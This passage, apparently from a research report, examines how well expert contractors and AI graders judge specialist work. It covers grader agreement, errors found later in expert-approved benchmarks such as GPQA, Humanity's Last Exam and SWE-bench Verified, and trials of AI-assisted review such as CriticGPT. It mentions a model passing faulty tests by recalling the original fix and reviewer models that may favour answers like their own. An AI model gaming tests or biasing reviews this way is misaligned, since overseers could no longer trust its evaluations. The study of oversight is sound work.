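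Lawyers and finance experts seem to agree to a moderate degree too. When two experts graded the same answers on 101 PRBench tasks, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.589. The best AI grader's average kappa with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.605. The scores of FrontierFinance's human graders had a correlation of 0.986, but correlation doesn't measure whether graders give the same score. Two graders' scores would correlate perfectly even if one always gave ten points more than the other.

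### Comparing whole pieces of work

OpenAI did not use rubrics in its main measure for GDPval, a test based on professional work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work, such as a spreadsheet by a model and one by a human professional, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

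The graders agreed 71% of the time. Choosing the same winner counts as full agreement, choosing opposite winners counts as none, and one grader calling a tie while the other chooses a winner counts as half. Graders who picked winners at random would agree about 50% of the time, or somewhat more if they sometimes called a tie.

Experts with the right background and plenty of time still disagreed often. Some of the disagreement was over taste, since graders could consider style and layout as well as accuracy. They also agreed less about better models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a professional's. If that continues, experts will agree less as models improve.

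OpenAI then asked other experts to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. This review covered only GPT-5's losses, so it can't show how often a grader had preferred work with a catastrophic error, the mistake that matters most for false approvals.

### Discussion and confidence

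Research proposals are harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how far ten AI safety researchers agreed about such proposals. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each prompt's proposals from 1 to 5, using written guidance, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

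The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was little better than chance. Afterwards, it was higher only among researchers with strong confidence and did not rise overall. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so it could easily be several points off.

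For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and only where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. The estimate often combines scores from two people, because no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

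Baig and colleagues therefore raised agreement largely by leaving out the difficult cases. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear labels. But if a vendor discards uncertain verdicts, the developer learns little about the answers the experts found hardest to judge, which probably include many of the convincing wrong ones.

### Other ways to raise agreement

Some projects try to prevent disagreement before grading starts. The lawyers who worked on LexRubric first agreed on standards for recurring requirements, including how to score each level of quality. FinProBench flags subjective criteria for revision if they have no fixed standard. For example, "Gives clear safety advice" could become "Tells the parent to call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days".

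The HealthBench data suggest that better wording alone would help only a little. Physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for value judgments, but the wording and length of the criteria and answers together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Filling in missing information looks more promising, since disagreement was twice as common without it. If a parent asks about a child's dose without giving the child's weight, for example, one doctor might accept an answer based on age and another might insist that the answer ask for the weight. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and nobody has tested the idea by adding the information to the same conversations and having physicians grade them again.

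In TASTE, discussion seems to have improved agreement in a way that averaging scores did not. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's first scores with a partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%, about the same as before. In transcripts of the discussions, about a third of disagreements involved someone misreading the proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier research. More often, the researchers disagreed about what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

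### Whether higher agreement means higher accuracy

Discussion can increase agreement by correcting a misreading, which probably also makes the new verdict more accurate. Agreement also increases when one researcher talks another into a different view of what will work, but then both may be wrong. TASTE has no separate record of which proposals were good, so its data can't be used to tell these cases apart. Its paper calls the 77% "accuracy", but the figure measures agreement with one confident researcher. HealthBench's physician verdicts and GDPval's comparisons have no independent answer key either.

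The DeepFact researchers found that when a second specialist deferred to the first, agreement rose but accuracy did not. Rubrics can also produce agreement without accuracy, even when no grader defers to another. On HealthBench Professional, Dixit and Hosseini found that AI models agreed closely about whether answers met the physicians' criteria, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. On the same benchmark, Farrow and colleagues found that the scores barely distinguished sound answers from copies with a planted clinical error. Graders could apply the criteria consistently and still give full marks to an answer with the wrong dose, because none of the criteria covered the dose.

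## Errors found later in work that experts had approved

Experts reviewed several well-known test sets for AI models before their release, and other people have since looked for mistakes the experts missed. The experts were checking questions, reference answers and software tests written by people, not answers written by models. But like annotators who check model answers, they had to decide whether specialist work was right without always having the time or knowledge to be sure.

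A wrong reference answer can cause graders to mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. A model that picks the correct option 80% of the time answers 80 of those 100 correctly but gets no points for them. On the other 20, it picks one of the three wrong options, which matches the key about a third of the time, so about 7 wrong answers count as correct. The model scores 72.7% instead of 80%. If the key's author had a common misconception, the model may well share it, and more of its wrong answers will earn points. A perfect model would score only 90%, less than a model that had learned the key's mistakes.

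### GPQA's expert validators

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with unrestricted web access.

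*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists, who had PhDs or were working towards them, chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. The writers tried to write questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine, so the 34% doesn't apply to ordinary questions. But it suggests that half an hour of searching may not make up for a contractor's lack of expertise on hard enough questions.

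The specialists' answers differed from the answer key on 35% of questions, sometimes because the question was faulty and sometimes because the specialist made a mistake. The GPQA team read all the responses and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the specialist had explained their own mistake. These cases make up about 9% of all answers, so counting them as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore have been faulty, but the true share is probably lower, because other specialists may have been wrong without saying so.

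One physics question went through expert review with a wording error intact. It attributed Kraus operators, which describe how a quantum state changes, to the state itself. The first specialist answered incorrectly, blamed their own carelessness, and praised the question. The second specialist pointed out the faulty wording, but by then the only round of revision was over. A physicist could still work out which option the writer intended, so the error did not necessarily make the answer key wrong.

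Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that either both specialists answered correctly, or one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. This filter removes many bad questions, but not those where a specialist reached the writer's answer by faulty reasoning. Leading models now score above 90% on Diamond. If a fifth of the reference answers were wrong, a model would have to reproduce more than half of the errors to score that high. So either few of the answers are wrong, or models have learned the mistakes, which is possible because the questions have been public for three years.

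### Humanity's Last Exam and the five-minute limit

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI, and contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that several leading models first had to answer a question incorrectly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which people with graduate degrees then reviewed in two rounds.

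The reviewers were to concentrate on whether the question followed the guidelines, and they did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. A reviewer may notice in five minutes that a question is vague, but can rarely find out in that time whether a chemist's answer conflicts with published research. The DeepFact specialists, working in their own fields, spent about 17 minutes on their first check of each claim and still missed many errors.

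Requiring that models fail the questions probably also increased the share of wrong reference answers. The same can happen when a platform pays mathematicians only for questions that a model gets wrong.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects. It blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

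A conflict with a published paper is a good reason to doubt an answer, but sometimes the paper is wrong, or other papers support the answer. FutureHouse also has an interest in showing that AI literature searches can find what experts overlooked.

The organisers responded by checking the questions again and adding the results to their paper. They measured how often experts disagreed with the reference answer, and the result depended on what they counted as disagreement:

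| Who checked | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | All subjects | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published evidence | 29% |

The third row is close to FutureHouse's estimate, so much of the apparent dispute is about definitions. If one dissenter is enough to count a question as an error, the count will include some of the experts' own mistakes. If three experts each wrongly reject 5% of right answers, at least one of them will object to about 14% of the right answers (1 − 0.95³). But requiring more dissenters can miss real errors, because on a very specialised question the one expert who objects may be the only one who knows the subject.

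Phan and colleagues also describe a bug bounty, which invited the public to report faulty questions, and HLE-Rolling, a version the organisers planned to keep updating. Even by their lower estimate, about one answer in six or seven was in dispute after expert review.

### A fuller re-check of the same exam

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. The company's own experts then made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Another 1,143 were revised after two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the remaining 689 were still uncertain.

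Not all of the questions in the 73% were wrong. Some of the revised ones had a correct answer with a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others only needed their notation repaired. The team marked a question "uncertain" when it could not determine whether the question was sound.

The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the full text-only exam after the revisions. On just the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, it gained 38.04 points, from 14.44% to 52.48%. Its score on the unchanged questions should have stayed the same, so the changed ones make up about

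9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

of the text-only exam. The scores of four other models give the same percentage. The share with wrong answers could be lower, because the team repaired some questions without changing the answer, or higher, because it left the uncertain ones alone.

GPT-5.2's large gain suggests that the old key had often marked its correct answers wrong. But Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers to help decide which questions were suspect and sometimes how to repair them. Models' answers would therefore tend to match the new key more often even if some repairs were wrong.

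One of the corrected answers concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A second model drafts the next few words, and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question was how much of the draft the main model should accept if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that graphics chips can calculate the two sets of probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the main model rejects nothing when the probabilities are identical.

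A reviewer could easily have approved the original answer, because it describes something that happens on computer hardware and probably looked better informed than the simple answer. It could even be defensible if the question was about a working system and not the algorithm in theory. Other errors were plainer. A physics answer gave a negative value for an energy that has to be positive, and a chemistry question used wrong molecular masses, so its equations had no solution.

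Medicine had many wrong answers too. Of the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, 38.2% had an invalid answer and 58.6% had a valid one. Almost all the faulty answers the team corrected in these subjects were wrong, rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted. These figures cover only questions that had already failed the first stage, so they are not an error rate for medical questions in general.

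In the humanities and social sciences, most of the answers that had not passed were uncertain rather than wrong. The team repaired answers only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can more easily reproduce an answer. It put questions without objective answers in the uncertain group.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and must write a fix. Tests that the model can't see then determine whether the fix is correct, in place of a reference answer.

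Some of those tests were unfair, and some of the descriptions were too vague. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each one independently. It kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of models' programming ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

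In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects. The official repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name, but the task description never mentioned that name. A programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail before the tests checked what the code did.

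In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One task came from a repair that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one, in which the function left out zero as a solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

Three engineers could approve such tests because the tests match the official repair, including the function's name. To notice the fault in the first example, a reviewer has to imagine a different correct repair and check whether it would pass. To notice the fault in the second, she has to compare every test with the description. By 2026, OpenAI also had a clue that nobody had in 2024, because a strong model kept failing these tasks.

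Faulty tests can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model can pass such tests by remembering the original repair, while one that solves the problem on its own may fail. OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the set.

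The audit was less suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and a model usually passes a task with lenient tests. Researchers had already confirmed by hand that wrong patches could pass the benchmark's tests.

### What the error rates leave out

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited (59.4%), but it audited only tasks that were already suspicious, so the fault rate for the whole set is unknown. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 16.4%. If 5% of them were faulty, it would be about 20%.

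Picking out suspicious items for review is still a sensible way to find errors when experts' time is limited. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that does this by comparing many models' results. A good question is usually easier for models that do well on the rest of the test, so when strong models fail a question that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers used such patterns to pick 50 questions for an expert to review, and the expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed.

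Many of the wrong keys that were found came from question writers misreading "constant rate" and treating depreciation or percentage growth as the same amount each year. For example, a car worth $10,000 that loses 10% of its value every year is worth $8,100 after two years, but a key with this mistake would give $8,000. The method works when strong models avoid the mistake in the key. It would probably miss a question where the models all make the same mistake as the question writer, because their results would look normal.

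Even an accurate error rate for a finished set would not show how good the reviewers were, because it also depends on how many wrong answers they received. Suppose 20% of the answers in a finished set are wrong. If half of the submitted answers were wrong, the reviewers did fairly well, approving wrong answers only a quarter as often as right ones. If 20% of the submitted answers were wrong, the review did not lower the error rate at all. To calculate a false approval rate, researchers would also need to know how many wrong answers the reviewers rejected, and none of these re-checks measured that.

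People may also make different errors than models do. A chemist who writes a question may rely on an outdated paper or forget an exception, while a model may cite a paper that doesn't exist. Expert contractors have a different role from the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, who could ask a contributor to improve a question. A contractor who checks a model's answer often has to judge it as it stands.

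Errors are more likely to be found in a public test set than in a contractor's private verdicts, because many developers run their models on the same questions and a good model may disagree with a wrong answer key. FutureHouse and OpenAI both found errors after seeing how AI systems performed. A doctor's approval of one answer in a private batch gets no such scrutiny unless the vendor or developer arranges it, for example by having specialists reconsider disputed labels, as DeepFact did. Mistakes in a private rubric are just as hard for outsiders to find.

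## Experiments that give checkers help from an AI model

Vendors forbid contractors from consulting chatbots on their own, but a developer can build a model's comments into the task. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared contractors' reviews of ChatGPT's code with and without CriticGPT's help. The models are long out of date, but the reviewers were working contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT.

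### CriticGPT

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code and read reference manuals. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, typically because the text was not in English or the task was broken. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless found that contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library, so some apparently reviewed code they did not know well enough to judge.

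The experiment used two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into some of ChatGPT's answers, preferably ones that a critic model missed at least once in three attempts. The other, natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier contractor had already caught. Neither set included a model's own mistakes that contractors had missed, which are the errors that matter most for false approvals.

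Contractors who got help started with a review prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added their own. Other contractors then scored the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more inserted bugs than unaided contractors did. Contractors preferred its reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. Contractors who used CriticGPT overlooked fewer serious problems than unaided contractors did, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. They did remove some of its false alarms. CriticGPT alone reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than unaided contractors did, and contractors who used it fell in between.

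These scores are for written reviews, so they don't give a false approval rate. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring one when they ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

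The comparison mixes two effects, because CriticGPT both selected the answers for review and supplied an argument against them. It may have selected worse answers, or its critiques may have led some reviewers to mark down good ones. A second review of the same answers without the critiques would have helped separate these effects.

### Help with fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind varied what an AI fact-checker showed people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. Careful human raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

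The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies, were right 75.1% of the time on their own. But the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues used these hard sentences to compare nine kinds of help. They gave each kind to a separate group of about 72 people and had another group work unaided.

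Only one kind of AI help clearly improved accuracy. It showed people search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3% with it. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored 86% when the AI was right, the best result of all. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the page warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. Search results without selected quotations made little difference, and neither did two opposing arguments shown side by side.

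In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. Expert contractors may resemble these practised raters more than they resemble the beginners.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 416 Prolific raters judged 3,957 items, including possible lies by models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters saw up to three possible answers with reasons. Others saw the question split into parts, many of which an AI model had already answered. Majority verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with possible answers and 64.5% with the question split into parts.

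These averages include a large loss on questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, where raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% when they saw possible answers. The list often contained the right answer, but raters seldom chose it when the model had ranked another one first. On one set of questions about lying, they picked it only 11% of the time in such cases, even though the list was in random order and did not show the ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the better argument. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between groups do not establish cause.

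### Doctors who see a model's answer

AI help can mislead specialists too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their residency. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

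The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors were right in 48 of those (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. CORA was right 87.5% of the time overall, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

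When a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the doctor was more likely to give up the right answer if they thought a citation supported CORA. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been readier to see support in a citation. Still, asking doctors to read the sources is not a complete safeguard if they have already seen the wrong conclusion.

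The next table shows how accuracy changed with help, in percentage points. The figures for the doctors are calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts.

| Help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, no verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8 | +2.5, possibly chance |
| An answer with citations (Chanda and colleagues) | +16 | −18 |
| Up to three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7 | −16 |
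| Questions in parts, many already answered (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14 |

If contractors' accuracy changed as the doctors' did, help would raise their average accuracy as long as the model was wrong less than about 47% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement, even if contractors were approving more of the errors that the helper had also missed.

Other trials also found that doctors using a model do not necessarily do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several of them. In one randomized trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, published in 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

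The results for legal review are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. They followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

### Finding flaws in long solutions

Contractors often have to judge a long explanation as well as its conclusion. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of long solutions with known or expert-marked errors, for testing how well people and models find the errors. Building the collections also showed how experts react to a model's wrong arguments.

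For the medical collection, doctors read GPT-4's explanations for 319 exam questions. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-4's answers disagreed with the exam's answer key on 255 of them. A medical resident and a second doctor, usually a British general practitioner, each gave their own answer and assessed the model's. They could search the web but did not see the key. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

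The resident chose the same answer as GPT-4 on about 201 of the 255 questions. Since GPT-4 was right on only 64, the resident must have shared its wrong answer on at least 137, or 54% of the total. For the second doctors, the minimum is 42%. Some of these shared answers may not have been mistakes. The exam was American, and on 97 questions neither doctor agreed with the answer key, so the key may have been wrong or British practice may differ. Selecting for questions that GPT-4 fails also makes faulty keys more likely, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

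Partway through, the researchers told the doctors that GPT-4 got only about 20% of the questions right. The resident then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The second doctors' agreement hardly changed.

Programmers did much better on 650 short programs, half of which had a bug. Surge AI recruited two programmers for each program, and both gave the expected verdict on all but 32 programs, so they missed at most about 10% of the bugs. Wen's students, by contrast, approved about 30% of wrong programs even before the disputed training. Recchia and colleagues' programmers had to supply either one test that the program failed or four that it passed, and they saw the model's arguments only afterwards. Having to supply tests may have made them more careful, but the two studies also used different programs, and the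 students had only ten minutes.

Experts agreed less about individual sentences. In arguments about surgery written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at least one of two medical reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. In the other 479 cases, one reviewer either missed a flaw or saw one that was not there.

Recchia and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that experts beat the best of them on some tasks. Those scores date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. In DeepFact, a checker built on the newer GPT-5 did much better than unaided specialists, though on a different task.

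### Pointing to an error or replacing the search

A critique can direct a contractor to something she can verify. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with that name, and CriticGPT's critique was that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by trying `/safedir2`. If a model's comment raised the question of when Anna's tax break runs out, the tax lawyer would count the months and find the deadline, whether or not she trusted the model.

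A critique can also replace the contractor's own search. Suppose a model comments that a chemotherapy dose follows the standard protocol. A general practitioner who doesn't have the protocol can't check the comment, and if she is short of time, she may stop looking. The result is then much the same as copying a chatbot's verdict.

Both kinds of critique produce the same verdict when the model is right, so an experiment has to include critiques that are wrong in known ways. Researchers could take answers whose errors they already know, assign the critiques at random, and have a comparison group check the same answers without help. The two explanations predict different results:

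| Critique | If the checker verifies it | If it replaces her search |
|---|---|---|
| Names a real error | She rejects the answer | She rejects the answer |
| Names an invented error in a right answer | She approves the answer | She rejects the answer |
| Finds nothing wrong in a wrong answer | She catches as many errors as without help | She catches fewer |

The last row matters most for false approvals, because the helper may also miss a convincing error. CriticGPT's evaluation on known bugs mostly concerned the first row. An experiment could also give some checkers only a location, such as "check line 12", with no explanation. If they found as many errors as checkers who read the full critique, the critique's value would be in showing checkers where to look.

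None of these experiments used the whole design. The fact-checking study came close by separating evidence from verdicts. Its results suggest that quotations help people do their own checking, while a verdict with reasons partly replaces that checking. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and some quotations behind wrong verdicts may have been sound. That would make showing people quotations look safer than it is.

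Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that making people decide before they see a model's advice can reduce over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. Chanda's doctors all decided first and still gave up correct answers. The study can't show whether deciding first reduced their over-reliance, because no group saw CORA's answer from the start. DeepFact's specialists also reached their own verdicts first, and they rejected most of the AI checker's mistaken challenges.

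### Models as reviewers

A developer can also let a model give the verdict and send people only the cases it is unsure of. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority verdict of unaided raters for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters had quotations to help them. Practice may explain part of that gain, since accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters in the later round.

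The method doesn't catch wrong verdicts that the AI is confident about. Of the AI's roughly 236 wrong verdicts, only about 111 were in the uncertain group. Nobody checked the other 125, which made up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version.

Combining verdicts helped even less in later studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported an improvement of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. On average, combined verdicts scored 0.3 points lower than those of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

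Using a reviewer model from another company doesn't make its mistakes independent of the first model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the two models count as 1.25 independent reviewers, and a model with a group of human raters counts as 1.42. Sonnet was slightly more accurate than the people, but people could correct more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini could.

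A model may also lack the skill to review expert work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models could still be useful reviewers, because judging work takes different skills from doing it. But if a reviewing model gave higher scores to answers like its own, a contractor who correctly rewrote a model's answer could score lower than one who left it alone. A vendor could test for this by hiding gold items, in this case corrections that specialists have already confirmed, among the work the model reviews and counting how often it rates the original mistake higher.
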